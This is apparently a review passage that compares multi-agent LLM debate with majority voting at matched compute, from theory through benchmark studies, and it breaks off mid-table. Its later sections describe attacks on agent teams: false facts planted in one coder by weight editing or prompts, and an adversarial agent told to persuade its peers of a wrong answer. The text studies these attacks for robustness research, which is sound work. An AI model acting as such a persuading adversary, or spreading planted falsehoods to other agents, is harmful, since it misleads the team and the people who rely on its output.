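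In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general condition for extra evidence to raise an agent's belief in the right answer. The share of that evidence favouring the right answer must exceed the agent's existing belief in it. If that belief is 0.9, for example, more than 90% of the extra evidence must favour the right answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar condition by adding a term for the agent's critique of what it reads, and reports that training for debate can make this critique favour the truth.

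Zhao and colleagues found direct evidence that reasoning can favour the right answer. They took saved debates in which some agents were right and some wrong, removed all stated answers from the reasoning, and matched correct and incorrect arguments in length. Models gave the right answer more probability relative to its rivals after reading the correct argument than after reading the incorrect one. An agent that only counted answers would have shown no difference. They tested two models on two benchmarks, with 50 debates for each combination, and the smallest difference was about 2 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about seven.

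Whether this advantage survives in an actual debate depends on what else the agents do. Zhao and colleagues split debate's gain over an initial vote into three parts:

D − V = (right answers recovered from a minority) + (right answers no agent had at first) − (correct votes spoiled)

In their tests, debate improved little on the vote for Qwen2.5-3B, as the neutral theory predicts, but it beat the vote for the newer Qwen3-4B. At a similar budget, ordinary debate among four Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% and a vote of 20 samples averaged 71.6%. For OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of Qwen3-4B's lead came from a set of 60 questions on morals, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points. The methods also used different sampling settings, so the evidence for debate is promising but not strong.

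Other results suggest that discussion does not reliably favour the truth. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, and *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) counted slightly more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right when agents adopted answers after reading peers' reasoning. *Martingale Score* (2025) reports that a model's existing opinion consistently predicts how its belief will change as it reasons, which is evidence against the idea that models update neutrally. An agent that becomes more attached to its first answer is harder both to correct and to mislead.

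The theory also assumes a fixed list of answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative tasks have no such list and their results vary in quality, so the proof does not rule out improvement there. Even for ordinary questions, different assumptions lead to a different theorem. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues, who modelled debate as inference about underlying concepts and found conditions under which it beats a majority vote.

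### One misled agent in the same model

Choi and colleagues extend the theory to agents with different beliefs. If all the agents read one another and have the same total tally, the group's average belief is a martingale, even though individual beliefs can drift. The theory can therefore be applied to a group with one misled member.

Suppose two uninformed agents have tallies of 8 and 2, for a belief of 0.8, and a misinformed agent has tallies of 3 and 7, for a belief of 0.3. Their average belief is 0.633. After one exchange, the misinformed agent's expected belief rises to 0.377 and each uninformed agent's falls to 0.762. The average is still 0.633. The misinformed agent has partly recovered, but only because the others have moved towards it.

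This trade lowers the probability that a majority of the three agents is right from 0.736, as in the three-vote example with one misinformed sample, to 0.714 after one exchange. Further rounds bring the three beliefs closer together and lower the probability below 0.70. Under the neutral theory, D(1) − V(1) is therefore slightly negative in this example, meaning that discussion removes some of the protection that dilution gave.

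The group's average belief also depends on how firmly the misled agent holds its view. Suppose the false passage leaves that agent with the same belief of 0.3 but three times the total tally, 9 against 21. It then hardly changes its belief after hearing the others, while they change theirs as much as before, and the group's average falls to 0.618. If the agent has half the usual tally, it changes its belief more easily and the average rises to 0.649. A passage that makes an agent stubborn is therefore more dangerous to a group than its effect on a lone agent suggests. For discussion to protect the group beyond dilution, the agents must recognize that the misled agent's argument is weaker, or the misled agent must give way more easily than its peers.

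### Pushing the debate towards the right answer

If neutral updating is the problem, one remedy is to protect correct answers. Choi and colleagues first tried this with an oracle, a program with access to the correct answer. Once an agent answers correctly, the program keeps that answer for the rest of the debate. After five exchanges of decentralised debate, this raised Qwen's average from about 71% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for the vote.

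This result is less impressive than it looks, because agents get repeated attempts and the oracle keeps every correct answer. An agent guessing at random among four options would find the right answer within six attempts 82% of the time. Huang and colleagues had raised the same objection to earlier self-correction experiments.

The two practical versions use the majority answer instead. In one, an agent whose answer matches the last round's majority keeps it. In the other, each agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise answers again. After five exchanges, the two versions averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, well above ordinary debate. But no version of either method averaged more than about 76.3%, so neither matched the plain vote, which needed only the first five answers. Much of the gain came from arithmetic and GSM8K, where ordinary debate had reduced accuracy the most.

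Following the majority also has the same limits as dilution. It often protects a group when one agent in three is misled, but when two are misled, it helps make the group more likely to keep the wrong answer.

Confidence is another possible signal. Zhu and colleagues proved that if more confident answers are more often right, and agents weight answers by confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises during debate. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the team trained agents to report their confidence more accurately and to use each other's confidence. On eight test sets, debate among trained Qwen2.5-7B agents beat a majority vote by 0.2 to 3.9 points. The training also rewarded correct answers, and the results do not include a vote among the trained agents, so some of the improvement may come from better individual answers. A false passage would test this method severely,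 because an agent that trusts the passage may be confident for the wrong reason.

Some tasks have a dependable signal, such as the result of running code against tests or checking a proof by computer. Debate could use this signal to keep correct work. A much simpler procedure, which samples one model several times and picks an answer that passes, could use it too, so that procedure is the baseline debate has to beat on these tasks.

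### Blaming the incentives

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation for why debate disappoints, based on the agents' incentives, and do not discuss the martingale proof. They analyse a case in which two debaters disagree about a yes-or-no question and a judge decides after reading their messages.

In competitive debate, each debater tries to win whether or not it is right. Economists call this cheap talk, because debaters can send any message without penalty and their interests differ from the judge's. It has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information about the truth and the judge does best to ignore them. Competition alone therefore can't guarantee any improvement, although it may help in particular cases. Chen and colleagues classify the original protocol as consensus-seeking debate, in which agents have a reason to agree. Their model treats consensus as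 a filter that discards disagreements, and those disagreements may be what would have changed the judge's mind.

Their alternative, ColMAD, asks debaters to help the judge find the truth. If the first answers agree, there is no debate. Otherwise each debater defends its answer, supplies evidence the other missed, accepts the other's valid points, and states its confidence and a possible flaw in its own case. A program checks that quotations match the source text, and the judge then decides.

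In the theory, collaborative debate ranks first, consensus second and competition last. This is partly because the definitions use the worst equilibrium for competition and the best for the other two. Prompting a model to seek the truth also doesn't ensure that it will.

The main experiments used three sets of 140 responses by GPT-4, and the task was to decide whether each response contained an error. The score was F2, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty responses that are flagged) and gives more weight to recall. The table shows averages over ten runs.

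| Debaters | Better single model | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The first model in each pair also acts as the judge. The collaborative rules do much better than the competitive ones, but they beat consensus-seeking debate by at most 2.6 points. When GPT-4o-mini is paired with the much weaker Mistral Small, collaborative debate scores lower than GPT-4o-mini alone.

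The baselines are better than in most studies of debate. Chen and colleagues compared ColMAD with self-consistency at the same total number of tokens, about 14,700 per question, and with a vote over answers from both models that used up to 28 calls. ColMAD beat both. The vote is the most important comparison because it uses the same two models, and its score levelled off at about 82, only one or two points below ColMAD's ten-run averages for GPT-4o-mini and Llama.

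The F2 score is a weak basis for such a small lead. About 62% of the responses contained errors, so a checker that flagged every response as faulty would score about 89, above the average for any of these systems. A higher F2 may therefore mean that a debate made the judge more likely to report errors, without making it better at telling good responses from bad. The F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight, has a similar problem. Flagging everything would score about 77, and in a single run ColMAD scored about 76 with GPT-4o-mini and Llama.

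Evidence from other tasks is limited. ColMAD with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B reached 90.6% on GSM8K with 16 calls, while Qwen alone reached 90.8%. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, ColMAD scored 20% and Qwen 13.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

Changing the incentives also did not make debate among copies of one model better than a single call. With GPT-4o-mini as both debaters and the judge, ColMAD averaged about 81 on F2 and a single call 82. That fits Choi and colleagues' result for identical agents. Chen and colleagues also found that consensus-seeking agents resolved their disagreements largely without regard to which answer was right, much as the neutral theory would predict.

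## Twenty-three models at a fixed budget: what should be counted

Most earlier comparisons used between one and four models, and few gave voting as many calls as debate. In September 2026, Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of calls for 23 open-weight models from eleven families, with between 0.6 billion and 109 billion parameters. They compared each three-agent, three-round debate with a vote over nine independent samples from the same model, and debates among five and seven agents with votes over 15 and 21 samples. The study took more than 5,500 runs, most of them on 100 problems. It deliberately used models much weaker than the best current ones, because a model that already answers nearly everything correctly leaves almost no room for debate to improve its answers.

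The table shows averages over all 23 models. The first four rows give the percentage of correct answers. The last row gives the percentage of checkable claims in biographies that a panel of models judged true.

| Task | One agent | Debate, nine calls | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
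| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate beat the single agent by three to seven points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Nine votes matched debate on GSM8K and MMLU and beat it by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. The large gap on biographies is harder to interpret because Ferreira and colleagues pooled the claims from all nine drafts and scored them together instead of taking a vote. They attribute part of the gap between nine drafts and one to this pooling, although the debate score also pools three drafts.

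The single-agent column may understate the accuracy of a single response. After answering, the agent received an instruction to double-check its answer, and Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that such checks can lower accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B scored only 17% on MMLU in this column, which is below chance, but 45% with voting. Some of debate's lead over a single agent may therefore come from a weak baseline.

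### Nine calls, or thirty-one samples

Because of rereading, debate used an average of 3.4 times as many total tokens as the vote, ranging from 2.3 times on arithmetic to 4.1 on biographies. It also took 1.6 times as long, averaging 20 minutes per 100 problems on a workstation with two consumer graphics cards, compared with 12 minutes for the vote. The vote's nine samples can run in parallel, while each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one.

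*PACE* gives a formula for the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as a debate. Suppose N agents answer and then exchange answers T times, and each agent reads only its peers' latest answers. The number of samples is

k = N(T + 1) + T·N(N − 1)·r

where r is the response's share of the tokens in one sample, counting both question and response. The first term covers the calls themselves. The second covers rereading, since in each exchange N agents read N − 1 answers. For three agents and two exchanges, k = 9 + 12r. If a response is four times as long as the question, r is 0.8 and the debate costs as much as 18.6 samples.

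If prompts keep every message from all earlier rounds, the second term becomes ½N²T(T + 1)r, and the same debate uses as many tokens as 30.6 samples. Ferreira and colleagues measured a ratio of 3.4, so a vote matched on total tokens would have had about 31 samples instead of nine.

The budget could also be counted in money. Vendors usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, so the cost ratio in this experiment would lie between the ratios for generated tokens (1.06) and total tokens (3.4). *PACE* lists six resources a comparison might match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six, so the experimenter should choose which to match before seeing the results.

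*PACE* also argues that the budgets often don't need to be exactly equal. A comparison can show a gain from debate only if the baseline uses at least as much of the chosen resource as the debate does. It can rule out a gain if the baseline uses no more than the debate and scores at least as well. The nine-sample vote used far fewer total tokens and less time than debate, so its ties and its one win count against debate on both measures.

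A small experiment in *PACE* illustrates the rule. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote of 16 samples scored 58.1% using about 14,000 tokens per question. Given the uncertainty, debate could still be up to 3.5 points better at equal tokens, but the experiment gives no evidence that it is.

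### Limits that handicapped one side

Debates can also fail because they fill a model's context window, the maximum number of tokens that its input and response can occupy together. Some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, and a debate's transcript grows with every round. Five of the 23 models ran with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, which their debates filled. The agents then returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated, at least 93% of their last-round responses were empty on three of the five tasks.

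With these runs included, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points on average across all team sizes. Excluding them reduced the gap to 0.30 points. When Ferreira and colleagues repeated them with a window of 131,000 tokens, the gap fell to 0.06. Nearly all of debate's apparent deficit came from a setting in the software that ran the models. The table above uses the corrected runs.

Another setting put voting at a disadvantage on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Debate led the nine-sample vote by four points in a pilot with seven models and by 3.2 points with all 23. The software was supposed to give reasoning models 40,960 tokens of thinking, but it identified them by name and missed eight, which got the default of 4,096. Independent samples often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, while debating agents could build on their peers' answers in later rounds. With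 the full allowance, debate scored 54.3% and voting scored 54.9%.

After this correction, debate typically generated 0.6 times as many tokens as the vote on GPQA, because agents that had read an answer reached their own sooner. Debate therefore needed fewer generated tokens to reach the same accuracy. However, it could use far more total tokens, since prompts in the third round reached 100,000 tokens or more for models that used the full allowance.

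Some of the other results may need the same correction. On MMLU-Pro, three Qwen3.5 models scored 8 to 11 points lower when voting over nine samples than when working alone. Voting rarely lowers scores that much. A limit on thinking is a plausible cause, because the lone agent had extra rounds to finish its reasoning.

### Mixed teams against a vote by the same models

Earlier work claimed that debate works better with different models but did not compare it with a vote over those same models. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4% accuracy and voting 89.4%. The difference was 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61), and it was 0.93 points on a second set of problems. Giving more weight to the votes of the more accurate models increased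 the difference to 1.35 points.

Debate did best in teams of three strong models, scoring 93.7% against 93.2% for voting. It did worst in teams of one middling and two weak models, scoring 80.8% against 83.7% for voting. Persuasion should help most in teams of one strong and two weak models, since the strong model can be outvoted but might persuade the others. Debate trailed voting there too, by 1.9 points, although that difference could be due to chance.

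Mixing models did help. In 19 combinations of team and task, a debating team beat its best member by at least ten points. But in those same cases, voting beat the best member by 16.4 points on average and debate by 13.5, so the benefit came from having several models rather than from debating.

In larger teams of five agents drawn from four models, debate roughly tied with a vote of 15 samples. When two of the five agents used the weakest model, debate won by 2.8 points on MMLU. That is the only clear win for debate among 20 combinations of team type and task, and with so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

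### Wrong majorities that debate overturned

Debate did correct mistakes in these experiments. When most of the first answers were wrong, teams of different models reached the right answer 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Individual agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. The neutral theory of Choi and colleagues predicts that the two should balance on average, so discussion here moved agents toward the right answer more than the theory predicts.

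An overturned majority is still weak evidence of persuasion, because further independent votes overturn wrong majorities too. If every sample is right with probability 0.6 and the first three votes produce a wrong majority, adding six more votes makes the final majority right 49% of the time. With a probability of 0.7, the figure is 70%. Because wrong majorities are more common on hard questions, real rates would be lower, but not zero.

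Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, and was about the same after three more. Anyone who uses debate can therefore stop after one exchange and avoid processing the longest transcripts.

### Results in debate's favour

*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) reports that debate outperformed a vote with the same number of calls. The task was to infer product attributes, such as a pendant's shape, from pictures and descriptions. On 1,610 products, a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.68%, a vote over ten calls 86.69%, and a debate between two agents over five rounds 87.91%.

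Their results by number of rounds give a different figure for the same debate. Two agents over five rounds score 86.83%, which is 0.14 points, or about two products, above the vote. The higher figure of 87.91% matches the result of picking the best number of rounds separately for each product category. That choice requires knowing the correct answers, and the vote had no such advantage. Debate reached 87.42% after two rounds, with only four calls. That is more promising, but two rounds was also the best of several settings they tried on the same products.

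*PACE* re-examines nine published studies in a similar way. It finds 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single response and the study also reported a result from several samples. In 53 of them, the team did not beat the sampled result. In most of those 53, the team's lead over the single response was small enough to be noise. The nine studies are not a representative selection, since six set out to test multi-agent methods sceptically.

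*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) is the only study in that audit with a positive average against a sampled or matched baseline. It reports that, at comparable compute on MMLU-Pro, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents, in which later models combine the answers of earlier ones, beat it by 2.7 points. The study varied the number of agents, models and rounds and plotted accuracy against compute. *PACE* objects that comparisons read from such plots don't match compute on each question, and the best of many configurations can also look good by luck. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that groups of models always tie with single models at equal compute, particularly when the group uses mixture-of-agents.

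A shared token limit can be misleading in another way. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) allowed every method to generate up to 960 tokens per question. A single response could use all 960, while each of three votes could use 320. A two-agent debate divided the tokens among seven calls, the last for a moderator's verdict. The tasks were GSM8K and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

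| Task and model | One response | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate came first only with Llama on MuSiQue, by ten questions out of 300. Both methods had the same limit there, but debate used much more of it. Across the two models, the median debate on MuSiQue generated 422 to 518 tokens and the median vote 26 to 117, so voting could have taken many more samples within the limit. Debate's whole lead came from 74 questions on which the three votes gave three different answers. Voting was right on 16% of these and debate on 35%. Taking more samples is an obvious way to break a three-way split, but the study did not try it.

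The GSM8K settings may have lowered the scores of both debate and voting. Each debating agent had only 192 tokens for its first solution, which may explain why Llama did so badly. The vote with Ministral scored 16 points below a single response. Hu and colleagues suspect that the temperature was too high for arithmetic, and some samples may also have reached their 320-token limit. Debate's lead over the vote with Ministral is therefore not good evidence for debate.

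### One agent with more time to think

A reasoning model can also use extra compute for one longer chain of thought. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared this with five kinds of team. The single agent could use the whole budget of thinking tokens on one attempt, while the members of a team shared the same budget. The budget counted only the tokens a model wrote as intermediate reasoning, not prompts or final answers. The test used four models and two sets of multi-step questions, MuSiQue and FRAMES.

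In the debates, two agents answered and criticised each other, and another call produced the final answer. In another design, several agents answered independently and a judge model picked the best one. The table shows the average percentage correct.

| Thinking-token budget | One agent | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
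| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Debate led clearly only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Its answers and criticisms did not count toward the budget, which may have helped it there. At larger budgets, the single agent was slightly ahead on average. The experiment did not include a majority vote, so it cannot show whether debate beats self-consistency. The design closest to self-consistency uses a judge, and debate beat it at small budgets and matched it at the largest.

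The budgets were also upper limits, so a model could use fewer tokens. On MuSiQue, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 250 when working alone, while a team that worked through the question in steps used about twice as many. The single agent's good results are therefore more convincing than they appear in the table, because it often achieved them with less thinking. In the main exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the single agent by three to five points at every budget from 500 tokens up. This lead is hard to credit to debate itself, because at most of these budgets it narrowed when Tran and Kiela encouraged the single agent to think for longer.

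They also argue from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing cannot add information. Agents write their messages from material that a single agent could read directly, so the messages can't contain more information about the right answer than the material does. A single agent that made ideal use of the material would therefore do at least as well as the group. Real models overlook or misread parts of long texts, so the theorem doesn't settle which method works better in practice.

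Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team that worked in steps did better at 70%. Replacing tokens with a mask symbol produced the same reversal, but the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. This suggests that a division of labour can help with badly corrupted input. It does not show that a team resists misinformation, since random tokens are not plausible falsehoods and the damage affected all of the team's input.

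### Current agent teams

Many multi-agent systems now divide up a job instead of having every agent answer the same question. These systems often have no single answer to vote on, so fair comparisons are harder to design. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of team with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using the same tools and scoring for all. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

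The single agent scored 76.7% overall. A debate team scored 74.7% with 1.4 times as many tokens, and ChatEval scored 74.9% with 4.3 times as many. Only EvoAgent, which gradually rewrites its agents' instructions, beat the single agent, scoring 79.7% with 1.3 times as many tokens. Almost two thirds of its net gain came from one reasoning benchmark, where it used fewer tokens than the single agent. Better instructions may therefore be as good an explanation for that gain as teamwork. The study has no voting baseline and no single agent with the same rewritten instructions.

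The results also depended on the model. With GPT-4.1, a team called Jarvis scored 46.7% on GAIA, a set of tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. The single agent scored 37.6% and used more tokens. When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-32B, all six teams did worse than the single agent. Each of these results comes from one run on 165 tasks.

Some newer benchmarks limit total tokens from the start. *MAC-Bench* (2026), which covers business and software tasks, caps each task at 5, 10 or 15 million input and output tokens for single agents and teams alike. Such a cap counts the tokens that teams reread, but it does not ensure that both sides use their full allowance.

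Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) covers much newer models. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, working either alone or as a lead agent that could delegate parts to as many as five other agents at once. The score is the average percentage of tests that an application passed.

| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent | Cost per app | Team | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
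| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6 | $1.22 | 84.9 | $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0 | $4.82 | 90.4 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5 | $4.08 | 91.2 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8 | $23.77 | 93.2 | $122 |

Using a team multiplied the cost per application by between 1.8 and 5.1, and the only statistically significant gain was the 7.3 points that Sol's team added at medium effort. That team cost 2.5 times as much as the single agent. Interpolating linearly between Sol's two single-agent results gives a score of about 83.5% for a single agent at the team's price, 1.4 points below the team. This estimate is rough because Vals AI did not test a single agent at that price or choose the best of several independent attempts, but it suggests that paying for more reasoning would have produced most of the gain.

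Most of the extra cost came from rereading, as it did in the debates. Each subagent had its own copy of the specification and its working notes, and the software sent these again with every call. The ranking by time differs from the ranking by cost. Sol's team at maximum effort finished in 28 minutes and the single agent in 38, which may justify the extra cost for someone in a hurry. Opus's team took 174 minutes at maximum effort, compared with 75 for the single agent.

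Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In one arrangement, 45 agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. In the other, agents worked independently on parts of the code Anthropic assigned them. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), while the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million).

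The coordinated agents could search anywhere, and about half their findings lay outside the core directories where the independent agents had to work. Within those directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per finding. By simple arithmetic, the group is still somewhat ahead, at about 4.9 flaws per million tokens, even when all the tokens it used elsewhere are counted against it, but 21 findings are too few for a precise comparison. Much of the group's original advantage came from the freedom to choose where to search, which independent agents could also be given. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so using both would find more flaws than using either alone.

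## One wrong agent in a team, reported without a matched baseline

Two studies, from 2024 and 2025, each put one wrong agent in a group of three. One found that the group recovered, and the other found that the wrong agent could badly mislead it.

Both main results compare a team with a wrong agent to the same team without one. The difference, D(1) − D(0), is the total effect of the wrong agent. Neither result compares the team with a matched independent vote, D(1) − V(1).

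### A false fact in one of three coders

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, built programming teams from small open-weight models. Each team had a project manager, three coders who worked on the program together, and an executor that ran it. For each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the researchers gave one coder a false version of a Python fact that the reference solution uses. In one problem, the false fact was that distinct(), rather than set(), removes duplicates from a list.

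They planted the false facts in three ways. ROME changes weights in one layer of the model. MEND uses a small second network to change weights in the last three layers. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the false fact in the prompt with some demonstrations. The table shows task success, the percentage of attempts that passed the tests, over five runs.

| Model | No edit | ROME | MEND | IKE |
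|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.73 | 29.94 | 28.85 | 31.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.46 | 70.98 | 71.34 | 71.71 |
| InternLM 7B | 5.00 | 5.37 | 3.90 | 3.54 |

Llama's largest loss is about 15 programs out of 820, and Qwen's is four. InternLM solved too few problems for its results to be strong evidence. Ju and colleagues concluded that these teams can recover by finding solutions that do not need the false fact.

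Two controls are missing. A lone coder with the same edit would show how much harm the team had to repair. Three coders working separately, one of them edited, would show how much of the protection came from having two unedited coders. Programs are harder to vote on than lettered answers, but software can run all three on the same inputs and take the most common output for each.

### How much there was to repair

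The evidence for self-repair comes from a language model that checked whether each finished program used the fact in question. Without any edit, 61.6% of Qwen's programs, 65.2% of Llama's and 78.2% of InternLM's already avoided it, so most programs had nothing to repair. Editing one coder raised the share by only 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points for Qwen and 3.2 to 5.6 points for InternLM.

One example is a function that computes a sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous four. The unedited Qwen team used append() to extend a list in all five runs. After one coder received an IKE edit that gave the method's name as add(), the team used append() in only two runs. In one of the others, it kept the last four terms in four separate variables, which also works. The example shows that the problem has several solutions, but a lone coder could have written this one too, so it isn't evidence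 that discussion found it.

The avoidance rates also give a rough estimate of how much the edit would have hurt coders working separately. If the edit ruined every program in which the edited coder would have used the fact, and programs that use the fact succeed as often as those that don't, a lone edited Llama coder would lose about 11 points (35% of a 31% success rate). Picking at random from three separately written programs, one of them by the edited coder, would reduce the expected loss to a third of that, or 3.6 points. The team's measured results ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.5.

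For Qwen, the same calculation gives a loss of 27 points for the lone coder and 9 for the random pick, but the measured loss was at most half a point. Self-repair could therefore account for more here, though only if the edits did ruin programs. A model that answers a question about set() wrongly may still write set() when it codes, in which case there was little damage to repair.

A further problem with IKE is that the added text can help. A prompt that names the wrong function for removing duplicates still reveals that the task involves removing duplicates. Ju and colleagues suggest this is why some edited teams improved. A team of five Llama coders scored 26.3% with one IKE edit and 21.3% without it. Testing a lone coder with the same added text would show how much of the gain came from the hint.

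### When the false facts multiply

Ju and colleagues also tested the limits of self-repair by giving the edited Llama coder five or ten false facts per problem. With ten ROME edits, the team produced a program in 62% of attempts, compared with 99% after one edit. They took this as evidence that a team can tolerate only a limited number of false facts.

Task success hardly changed, however, falling from 29.9% with one ROME edit to 28.4% with ten. The published definition of this measure counts a missing program as a failure, so most of the lost attempts must have been ones that would have failed anyway. If the measure was instead computed only over finished programs, the true success rate with ten edits would be about 18%, a much larger drop.

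In the same test, a measure called code decision robustness rose from 25% to 39%. It is how often two attempts at a problem end the same way, either both correct or both failing with the same type of error, so a team that often produces no program can look more robust. With ten IKE edits, the team still produced a program in 97% of attempts, and its task success fell by two points. This suggests that the collapse may come more from damaged weights than from conflicting knowledge, which is another reason to test the edited coder alone.

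### The revised paper

Ju and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025 and retitled it *When Disagreements Elicit Robustness*. The new version adds tests on factual reasoning, where an answer usually depends on a single chain of facts. Editing a critical fact had limited effect on programming, where the teams often avoided the edited fact, but substantially lowered success on the reasoning tasks, where they rarely did. Ju and colleagues now conclude that self-repair depends on how many paths lead to a solution.

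This claim is more careful and fits the earlier results better. It also makes the lone coder a more important control, since a single model can choose among the same paths. For the reasoning tasks, the informative control is a vote among three agents that answer separately. The two unedited agents should usually outvote the edited one, so a large drop in a discussing team might mean that the false fact spread. It might also mean that the unedited agents often disagreed with each other, which would let the edited agent's answer decide the vote.

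### An agent that argues for a wrong answer

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues gave one agent in each group of three a wrong answer and told it to convince the others. The software reminded that agent in every round to keep its answer. Ju and colleagues' edited coder had no such instruction and could change its answer, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

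The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and SCALR (questions before the US Supreme Court). Each test used 100 questions and five runs. The three agents answered once independently and then exchanged answers twice, making nine calls per question. Final accuracy was 10 to almost 40 points lower than in debates among three honest agents. Amayuelas and colleagues concluded that debate is usually vulnerable to an adversary and that persuasiveness is central to the attack.

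Some of that fall would have happened even if nobody had read the adversary's arguments. Suppose three honest voters are each right with probability 0.8, so their majority is right with probability 0.896. If an adversary that always votes for the wrong answer replaces one of them, the majority is right only when both remaining voters are, which has probability 0.8² = 0.64. The group's accuracy falls by 25.6 points without any persuasion. The misinformed sample in the earlier example lowered the group's accuracy by only 16 points, because it was right 30% of the time.

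For honest voters with any accuracy p, the loss is

(3p² − 2p³) − p² = 2p²(1 − p)

The lost vote alone lowers accuracy by 16 points when p is 0.9, by 25 points when p is 0.5, and by at most 29.6 points, when p is two thirds. A fall of 10 or 20 points is therefore no evidence of persuasion by itself, but a fall of almost 40 is harder to explain by the lost vote alone.

The baseline loses more accuracy when it makes as many calls as the team. The majority of nine honest votes is right with probability 0.980. If three of the nine are fixed on the wrong answer, at least five of the other six must be right, which has probability 0.655. Accuracy falls by 32.5 points without any discussion between the voters.

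Amayuelas and colleagues work through the three-vote case in an appendix, with the same figures, 0.896 and 0.64, but they do not subtract the effect of the lost vote from the falls they measured. Calculating that effect with a formula would be inaccurate anyway. GPT-3.5's honest agents were right 56% of the time before any discussion. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be right on about 31% of questions, but the measured majority vote, which included the adversary, was right on 47%. One likely reason is that both honest agents tend to get the same easy questions right. The adversary also occasionally gave the correct answer, despite its instructions.

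### Persuasion, measured after the vote is lost

The study's own data contain a better baseline. The agents write their first answers without seeing one another's, so the first-round majority is an independent vote among three agents, one of them an adversary. This is V(1) for this attack. The adversary votes in both the first and last rounds, so the change between them is D(1) − V(1).

The table averages the published results over the four sets of questions. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns show how often the other agents agreed with the adversary.

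| Model | Majority, first | Majority, last | Honest agents, first | Honest agents, last | Agreement, first | Agreement, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
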